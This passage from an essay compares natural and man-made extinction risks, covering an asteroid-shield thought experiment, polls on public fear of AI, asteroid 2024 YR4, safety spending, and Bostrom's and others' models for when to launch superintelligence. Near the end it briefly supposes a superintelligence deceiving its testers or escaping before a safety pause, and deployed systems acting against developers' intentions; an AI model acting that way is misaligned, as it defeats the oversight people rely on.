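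The deaths of eight billion people would probably not be much worse for being man-made, though it may seem worse for one person to be murdered than to be killed by lightning. If being man-made makes extinction 1% worse, a natural hazard that is just over 1% more likely than a man-made one deserves more concern, other things being equal. The cause makes a much bigger difference to whom we should blame.

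### A shield against asteroids

We can test both sides on a project that creates one extinction risk while removing a larger one. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They were worried about misuse, but a mistake could have the same result. Suppose asteroids currently give us a 10 in a billion chance of extinction each year. Suppose also that a deflection system would cut this natural risk to 1 in a billion, but add a 2 in a billion chance each year that its operators accidentally steer a large asteroid into the Earth.

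Each person's total annual risk of death falls from 10 in a billion to 3 in a billion. Among eight billion people, that reduces expected deaths from 80 a year to 24, so a consequentialist would choose the system over doing nothing. Hansson's objection to comparing unrelated risks does not apply, because the two dangers are now part of the same decision. His rule about fair systems probably allows this one, because everyone exposed to the new danger escapes a larger one and no group is sacrificed to protect another.

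An asteroid shield protects the same people it puts at risk, so it is more like surgery than like Foot's case, where the trapped motorist had nothing to gain from our drive. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 3% risk of death on an unconscious patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk, because the patient would presumably agree. The comparison is imperfect, since a conscious patient can refuse an operation and nobody can opt out of the shield. But letting one objector block the shield would leave everybody else in greater danger. Someone who gives extra weight to deaths we cause would reject the shield only if they counted each one as more than four and a half times as bad as a death we allow. Someone who thinks we may never impose any risk of extinction would reject it regardless of how the risks compare.

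The shield still has to be better than the alternatives. If telescopes could warn us decades ahead, we might build the deflector only when we needed it. If that removed 8 in a billion of the natural risk and added no new risk, the total would be 2 in a billion, and both sides would prefer the telescopes. Who had estimated the shield's own risk would also matter. If its builders had missed something and the true figure were 10 in a billion, the shield would make us less safe.

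The owners of a dangerous collider also could not excuse it by paying for the telescopes. The world would be safer with both than with neither, but it would be safer still with only the telescopes, so the collider would need a separate justification. The asteroid test is an even weaker excuse, because it would let the owners cite the risk from asteroids without doing anything to reduce it.

The two sides disagree when one generation bears the danger and later ones get most of the benefit. Suppose the shield is perfectly safe once it works, but the first test has a 2 in a million chance of killing everyone. The shield then removes a risk of 9 in a billion every year, so for humanity as a whole, the risk avoided exceeds the risk of the test after about 220 years. But a person with 50 years to live accepts a risk of 2 in a million to avoid one of only 0.45 in a million. Unless that person cares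 a great deal about posterity, the test is not to their advantage, and Hansson's rule would forbid it.

A consequentialist might approve the test for the sake of later generations, but would have little reason to hurry. If ten more years of work would halve its danger, waiting would remove a risk of 1 in a million and add only 0.09 in a million from the natural hazard. The smaller the natural risk, the less danger people face while waiting for a safer remedy.

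## How people and governments divide their attention

Philosophers disagree about whether a harm is worse when people cause it, but ordinary people tend to judge that it is. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, report four experiments on the subject. Participants thought the deaths of a given number of birds in an oil spill were worse if humans had caused the spill than if nature had. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about the risks.

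Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how one feels about its source. Someone who already dislikes nuclear power will find the same figure more worrying for a reactor than for a solar panel. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* (2024) cites these experiments and predicts that people with a Romantic view of nature will judge man-made hazards especially harshly.

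Such experiments show how people judge, but not whether they judge correctly. Siegrist and Sütterlin call the resulting decisions biased, which is fair if only the number of dead birds matters. But a participant might reasonably think that a company that has spilled oil once will do it again unless somebody objects, whereas objecting to nature is pointless. The nuclear result is harder to defend because the information about risk was the same, although participants may have known things about nuclear power that this information left out. If people fear AI more than asteroids, that is only weak evidence that AI is more dangerous, because they might fear it more even if the risks were equal.

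People also disagree with many philosophers about what would make extinction bad. Parfit expected most people to reject his view that the last deaths would matter most. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Most ranked a world with no catastrophe as best, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people as second, and one in which it kills everyone as worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked those participants which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. The table shows how many chose the step to extinction under different versions of the question.

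| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the question mentions the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would go on to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims and forget the future unless something reminds them of it. The American result for infertility could be due to chance. People working to reduce existential risk consistently thought the step to extinction was worse. They and the public would therefore disagree about how much a given risk matters even if they agreed on its probability.

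This experiment varied the size of the catastrophe but not its cause, so it doesn't show whether people would mind extinction less if an asteroid caused it than if an AI did.

### Fear and priority

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine ways humanity might end. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI came fifth, just ahead of an act of God at 42%, and 37% were concerned about an asteroid. Concern about AI and asteroids was fairly similar, although even the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI this century is nearly 4,000 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets.

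British adults are about as likely to name AI as natural disasters when asked, without a list, what could cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked for the three most likely causes in the next hundred years. It estimates that 9% would name AI and 10% natural disasters, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of 1,128 American adults picked nuclear war when they could choose up to three causes.

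Americans seem to have become more worried about AI since then. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. These polls worded their questions differently from YouGov's in 2023, so they don't show exactly how much opinion has changed.

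But few people treat AI as an urgent political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not include AI in their top two.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found the same gap for extinction from any cause. The median American in their first survey gave extinction a 5% chance this century, and the median Chinese participant gave it 15%. The median American thought the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant thought it would have to be 40%.

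The priority people gave to reducing extinction risk depended on whether they had to rank it against other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

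Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same about the whole world. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants were no more willing to put extinction ahead of other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change participants' priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

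Perhaps people set their priorities first and give probabilities only when asked. Or they may think that extinction is likely but that more spending would hardly help, which would be a good reason to put healthcare first. Most participants agreed that society could reduce the risk, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask by how much.

The probabilities people give are unreliable. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years, while DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that a third of people in an American study expected the world to end in their lifetimes. Some people may not have taken the end of the world to mean extinction, but a tenfold difference is still a good reason not to base a budget on such answers.

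### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

Governments can respond in a more orderly way when someone has measured the danger. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid now called 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the first calculations put the chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%.

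Asteroid 2024 YR4 was about 60 metres across, far too small to threaten humanity but large enough to destroy a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide group of observers and modellers, warned in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) that an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

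| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% |
| 23 February 2025 | 0.004% |

The probability rose for seven weeks and then fell almost to zero, although the asteroid never changed course. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better measurements shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Then the line shrinks again, Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls almost to zero. The real calculation is more complicated, but this is why the probability often rises just before astronomers rule out an impact.

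Agreed rules determined who was told about asteroid 2024 YR4. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when an asteroid more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Once 2024 YR4 met these criteria, NASA emailed the White House science office, the emergency agency FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department, stating "This is not an exercise." IAWN told the United Nations the next day, and the UN told its member states the day after. Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* describes this as the first time an asteroid had met the criteria.

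A second group, in which space agencies plan missions to deflect asteroids, had its own threshold of a 1% chance of impact within 50 years by an object more than 50 metres across. The asteroid met this threshold, but the agencies decided to hold off planning until the asteroid faded from view in April or May. This was sensible because the asteroid had a 96.9% chance of missing even when the estimated risk peaked. If a deflection mission cost $500 million, committing the money then would have wasted about $485 million on average. Waiting a couple of months used up little of the almost eight years before the possible impact.

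Meanwhile, astronomers had published more than 500 observations from at least 63 observatories and other instruments. They kept working even after wildfires in California destroyed the homes of 150 staff at the NASA laboratory that calculates impact risks and forced it to shut down a server. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) announced on 24 February that the asteroid posed no significant danger to Earth for the next century.

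Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but a team found two narrow opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. In September, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) put its diameter at about 61 metres and confirmed that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

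The rules worked because three centres calculated the probability separately and got similar answers. A government that wanted to act on superintelligence at a 1% chance of extinction would have to decide whose estimate to use. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median was 3%, which would have triggered a response, but the superforecasters' was only 0.38%. The government also couldn't expect a few weeks of observation to settle the question.

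### Where the money goes

NASA spent $296.7 million on planetary defence in fiscal year 2024, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). About 86% of this went to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. For 2026 the White House requested $266.3 million for the telescope, and The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress provided $300 million.

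In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science spending by 46% (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). But the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that a congressional committee has set aside $283.7 million to keep the launch of NASA's planetary defence telescope on schedule. NASA projects that planetary defence spending will fall to about $81 million in 2028, but by then the government should have finished paying for most of the telescope, so the drop would not mean it had stopped caring about asteroids.

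A total for AI safety is harder to find. Granted AI, a grants-software company, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received $55 million for AI standards and safety research in 2026. That figure leaves out companies, charities, universities and other governments, which together probably spend much more.

Far more money goes into building AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

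| Purpose | Amount for 2026 |
|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid telescope | $300 million |
| NASA's other planetary defence (request) | $38 million |
| AI standards and safety research at NIST | $55 million |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (plans) | up to $740 billion |

The four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day, which equals NASA's annual planetary defence budget roughly every four hours. Much of that money pays for data centres that run ordinary services rather than for work towards superintelligence, and capital spending differs from a research grant. Still, if only 1% of it went towards more capable AI, that would be $7.4 billion a year, more than a hundred times the NIST figure.

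Americans would probably be surprised by how small the safety budgets are. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, the median American participant guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and thought it should spend 11%. The guessed 2% would be more than $2 trillion a year, thousands of times what NASA spends on asteroids.

### Why the larger risk need not get the next dollar

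None of these totals shows where more money would do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* points out that a problem is more pressing, other things being equal, when it gets less attention than it deserves. A large danger may already have plenty of money, while a small one may lack something cheap and useful. We can write the benefit of an extra dollar as:

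**expected deaths prevented per extra dollar = R × e ÷ S**

Here *R* is the expected deaths from the hazard, *S* is what people already spend on preventing them, and *e* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For example, suppose a hazard has a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion of us, which is 8,000 expected deaths, and the world spends $100 million on it. If *e* is 0.1, another million dollars prevents about 8 expected deaths. If a second hazard is a hundred times more likely but already gets $20 billion, another million dollars prevents only about 4 with the same *e*, so the less likely hazard should get the money.

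Low spending on a hazard is a reason to spend more only if the money can buy something useful. Nobody spends anything on stopping nearby stars from exploding, but an extra million dollars wouldn't help, because *e* is zero.

Suppose a charity has $10 million and must choose between funding an asteroid search and funding AI safety. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity this century at 1 in a million. Suppose that the object would be one nobody has found yet, that the search would raise the chance of finding it in time by 20 percentage points, and that a deflection mission would then work half the time. The search would remove a tenth of the risk, or 800 expected deaths.

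A 1% chance of extinction from AI, which lies between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts', amounts to 80 million expected deaths, 10,000 times as many as from asteroids. If the $10 million only paid for repeating tests that every AI company already runs, it might reduce the risk by one millionth of its size. That would prevent 80 expected deaths, a tenth as many as the asteroid search would prevent, even though AI is far more dangerous.

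But if the money would pay for a promising method that nobody else will fund, it might reduce the risk from AI by one part in 10,000. That would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the search would. The two choices would prevent the same number if the AI project reduced the risk by one part in 100,000.

All the effects in this example are invented, and the AI effect is much harder to estimate than the asteroid one. Astronomers can count the asteroids a telescope finds and estimate how many are left. Nobody can observe a safety project removing one part in 100,000 of the risk from superintelligence, and a project might even increase the risk by making developers overconfident. Suppose the promising method has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by one part in 10,000 and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. It then prevents 1,600 expected deaths, twice as many as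 the search. If the odds are 52% to 48%, it prevents only 320, fewer than the search.

Searching for asteroids will also become less valuable as astronomers find more of them. Borzych writes that NEO Surveyor and the new Vera Rubin Observatory should discover about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current instruments can. After that, an extra search might raise the chance of finding a dangerous asteroid by 2 percentage points instead of 20 and prevent 80 expected deaths instead of 800.

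Spending on follow-up observations of known asteroids might do more good than spending on finding new ones. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) notes that small asteroids are far more common than large ones but soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground. As astronomers discover thousands more, they may be unable to track many of them for long enough to rule out an impact. Follow-up observations would hardly affect the risk of extinction, but they could give a city years of warning.

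## What follows if the project succeeds: models that weigh the gain against the danger

An asteroid has no benefits to weigh against its danger, so we only have to decide how hard to try to stop it. People are building superintelligence because they expect to benefit from it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that a safe superintelligence could invent defences against asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, or help people settle in space so that civilisation would outlive the Earth. If so, natural hazards are a reason to build superintelligence, and perhaps to hurry, though hurrying would leave less time to make it safe.

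### State risk and transition risk

Natural hazards are state risks, which accumulate for as long as we remain in a given condition. While we live on one planet without defences against a supervolcano, each century adds about as much risk as the last. Launching the first superintelligence would carry a transition risk, which we incur once, when we pass from one condition to another. If the launch went well, that risk would be over, and the superintelligence might then remove the state risks too. Bostrom introduced this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risks "step risks".

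Delaying the launch adds to the state risk we face, but it gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk. So people who agree that we should eventually build superintelligence can still disagree by centuries about when to do it.

### How long to wait

Suppose that a bad launch would kill everyone and a good one would end all other dangers. We then want the highest possible chance of surviving the wait and launching safely:

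**P(success) = e^(−μt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))**

Here *t* is the number of years we wait, *μ* is the yearly risk from everything else, *p₀* is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. The first factor is our chance of surviving the wait, which falls as *t* increases, and the second is the chance of a safe launch, which rises.

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to *p*. Another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by about *rp*, which is a proportional gain of *rp* ÷ (1 − *p*). The same year costs us a proportion *μ* of our chance of surviving. We should launch when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when:

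**p = μ ÷ (μ + r)**

The time it takes to get there is:

**t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(μ + r) ÷ μ)**

If the launch risk is already at or below μ ÷ (μ + r), we should not wait at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that this chance shrinks by a twentieth each year. Waiting one year would lower it to 9.5%, raising the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional gain of about 0.56%. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the risk of something else killing us during that year.

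| Yearly risk from everything else | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 170 years | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 years | 2% | 5% |
| 1 in 40 | none | 10% | 10% |

Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in a million a year. At that rate, anyone who launched at once to escape natural hazards would accept a risk of 10% instead of 0.02%. Natural risk would justify an immediate launch only if a year of research reduced the launch risk by less than about one part in 110,000. The conclusion hardly depends on Ord's estimate. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the most cautious upper bound inferred from how long humans have survived, the best wait would be about 85 years.

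A yearly risk of 1 in 40 is far too high for human extinction, but it is roughly the risk of death for a person with an average of 40 years left to live, if the chance of dying stays the same every year. For that person, another year of waiting brings a 2.5% risk of death and a gain of only 0.56%. Waiting would make sense only if the launch risk were above 33%. If the aim is to save people alive now, ordinary death is therefore a strong reason to hurry, even though the risk of natural extinction gives us almost no reason to.

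The rule can help us choose a launch date but not decide whether to launch, because it gives no value to anything that happens before the launch. If safety research made no progress, the rule would favor launching immediately even at a 99% risk, since some natural disaster would eventually kill us anyway. If the risk of such a disaster is one in a million a year, we would be giving up about a million years of ordinary human history for a 1% chance of something better.

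### What a one-year delay would do

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving alignment would take about 50 years of steady work. Each year of delay would then reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

The same year would add only 0.0001% of natural risk, using Ord's figures, so the benefit of waiting is about 10,000 times the risk it adds. McAleese then includes the other state risks, which are nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage among others. These raise the added risk from a year's delay to about 0.003%, still about 300 times smaller than the benefit.

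He admits that his figures for AI are very uncertain, but says an error of a factor of ten would not matter. He is right about natural risk, since his figures would have to be wrong by a factor of 10,000 to reverse that comparison. He is less careful when he writes that we could delay for 1,000 years without accumulating significant state risk. At 0.003% a year, the risk would total about 3%, which is a lot to accept if most of the safety work was finished after fifty years.

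McAleese thinks the best reason to hurry is the danger from other new technologies, especially engineered diseases. On Ord's figures, these technologies have about an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, nearly as high as the chance for AI. A safe superintelligence might help us survive these dangers, so it could be better to build it first. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is a little under 0.1% a year. That is about a tenth of the gain McAleese expects from a year of alignment research, so his figures still favour delay for now. But they would not favour delay for centuries, because alignment research would eventually run out of easy improvements. In the example above, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year reduced the best wait from 170 years to 33.

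We might also be able to slow the other technologies down. McAleese recommends what Bostrom calls differential technological development, delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments could restrict work on engineered diseases, we would have less reason to rush superintelligence as a defence against them. This would take a lot of international cooperation, and governments capable of that might also be able to agree on a slower AI programme.

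### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

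He restricts the paper to a person-affecting view, which gives moral weight only to effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he considers only people alive today. He leaves future generations to later work and does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

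**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, but life expectancy is only an average. At exactly 97% risk, people would live another 42 years on average, slightly longer than without a launch, but there would be a 97% chance that everyone died that day and a 3% chance that they lived for centuries. Bostrom discussed this in the comments on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to LessWrong, a website where many people who study AI risk write. He said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, which leaves out many important factors.

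#### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics, including Russell and Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation is likely to die within months. It may therefore be sensible for the patient to accept a substantial chance of dying during surgery. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but the disease could kill them first.

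The comparison works well for individuals, who will all die of something, but much less well for humanity as a whole, which has no known fatal disease. If natural hazards were the only other danger, humanity would be like a patient with a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, and no decent surgeon would offer that patient an operation with a 10% death rate. Even if other technologies raise the yearly risk to 1 in 1,000, the advice in the example above would be to wait 33 years.

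Russian roulette is also a poor comparison because it leaves out the benefits of success, and because waiting doesn't make the game any safer, whereas delaying a launch might.

#### Safety progress and discounting

Bostrom next allows the launch risk to fall over time. His formula for the best date is almost the same as the basic rule, but it also includes the years people live before the launch. The table shows some of his results, with and without a discount of 3% a year on future life.

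| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 20%, no discount | Risk now 20%, 3% discount | Risk now 50%, no discount | Risk now 50%, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

When research is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. When it is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to be worth the deaths that occur during the delay. The longest waits are warranted when research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is extremely high.

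Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one now. Most of the 1,400 years are so far away that discounting reduces them to about 33, while the 40 years we would have otherwise shrink to about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never, the highest launch risk worth taking therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, that limit would rise to about 72%.

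Bostrom's models probably overstate how many people would die during a short wait. They give everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 200 million deaths among eight billion people in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 1 in 130. The real rate is lower because most people die old. For a launch risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in his table is eight months. With a death rate of 1 in 130, the basic rule gives about ten years. The true answer would be somewhat lower because the people alive now would age during the wait, but it would still be several years.

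#### How much people dislike risk

Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. He uses a mild version of this effect, based on studies of how people value longer lives. It lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93% in the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400.

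Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, summarises a model by the economist Charles Jones in which society can switch on an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and must decide how long to leave it running. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with little aversion to risk would accept a considerable chance of extinction for faster growth, whereas a more risk-averse planner would accept almost none. If extra wealth soon stops making people much better off, no amount of money can compensate them for a serious risk of death. These models mostly concern wealth, and extra centuries of healthy life may keep their value for longer. But nobody has had to choose between 40 years of life and 1,400, so studies of ordinary medical decisions are weak evidence of what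 people would want.

#### Fast at first, then slow

Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into two stages. Until developers can build a superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will still apply. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of this second stage, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

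In this model the best plan is often to get to that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes without trying to demonstrate. It also requires that developers can study a superintelligence safely before they deploy it. If such a system could deceive its testers or escape, part of the transition risk would come before the pause.

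Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers repeat a safety test each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. He points out that this only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

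### People who are not in the model

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. Unlike a failed operation, which kills one patient, a failed launch would also prevent future people from ever living. If those people count, the yearly risk in the timing rule should be humanity's risk of extinction instead of an individual's risk of death, and the best delay grows from months to decades or centuries. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

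People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for our children is a reason to wait, but that it may be roughly cancelled out by concern for our parents, which is a reason to hurry. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needed a separate analysis, which he had not done. This is a serious gap, because hardly anyone has the opposite wish, that humanity should end, to cancel it out.

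Another reader tested how much the results of Bostrom's model depend on people caring only about themselves, by supposing that they would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make future generations more likely to exist. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. This lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the launch risk from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the wait becomes at least four years. The advice to hurry therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about what happens after them.

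Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks a view that ignores future people should not guide society at all. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The survey by Schubert and colleagues partly supports both of them, since most participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome but gave the last deaths no special weight.

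A third reader noticed that Bostrom's simplest model treats two very different launches as equally good. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because hundreds of millions of people would survive. Bostrom replied that the second is worse in other ways, since it makes people's fates extremely unequal and involves killing people instead of letting technology advance. These replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his simplest model leaves out.

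#### Asking the patient

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He doubts that they would get it. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

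Bostrom told his critics on LessWrong that his analysis could inform a decision no matter who makes it, just as a doctor can work out the odds before the patient chooses. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's worry that powerful people will use the results as a reason to act without asking anyone. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while keeping the option of saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state in the paper that he is not supporting any particular policy. But he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and readers are more likely to remember the analogy than the disclaimer.

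Waiting also imposes a loss on some people without their consent. Someone with a fatal illness might prefer an early launch and would lose the chance of one if the majority voted to delay. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. This is a good argument for counting their interests, but it does not give them a right to risk everyone else's lives.

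### Doubts about the promised lifespan

Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence would probably extend life greatly. Other critics are less sure that everyone would benefit. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. The case is extreme, since medicines usually get cheaper and reach more people over time. But the 97% assumes that everyone gets the treatment immediately, and Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that new medicines need long trials and take time to spread worldwide.

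Bostrom told another reader that he had chosen the 1,400-year lifespan "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. A longer lifespan would not change much, because the threshold is already close to 100%. The possibility of lives worse than death matters more. One commenter feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models do not include this outcome, and if it is at all likely, they overstate the case for launching early.

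There may also be safer ways to live longer. Several readers thought that ordinary medical research might slow ageing within a few decades, or that doctors could preserve people's brains in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a reason to wait. In his example, if we knew that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year delay than during a 10-year delay now. He estimates the effect of many other uncertainties in detail, but he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He told the readers that medical progress against ageing has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation. If AI speeds up medical research before it becomes superintelligent, past progress may be a poor guide to future progress.

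### When AI brings both kinds of risk

The models discussed so far treat the danger from AI as a single event. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that advanced AI also creates a state risk, because a system already in use could act against its developers' intentions at any time. Training a stronger system adds a transition risk. Slowing development then has a drawback even for someone who cares only about extinction, because it spreads the same improvements over more months and so exposes people to existing systems for longer. A complete pause stops the transition risk while it lasts, but the state risk continues.

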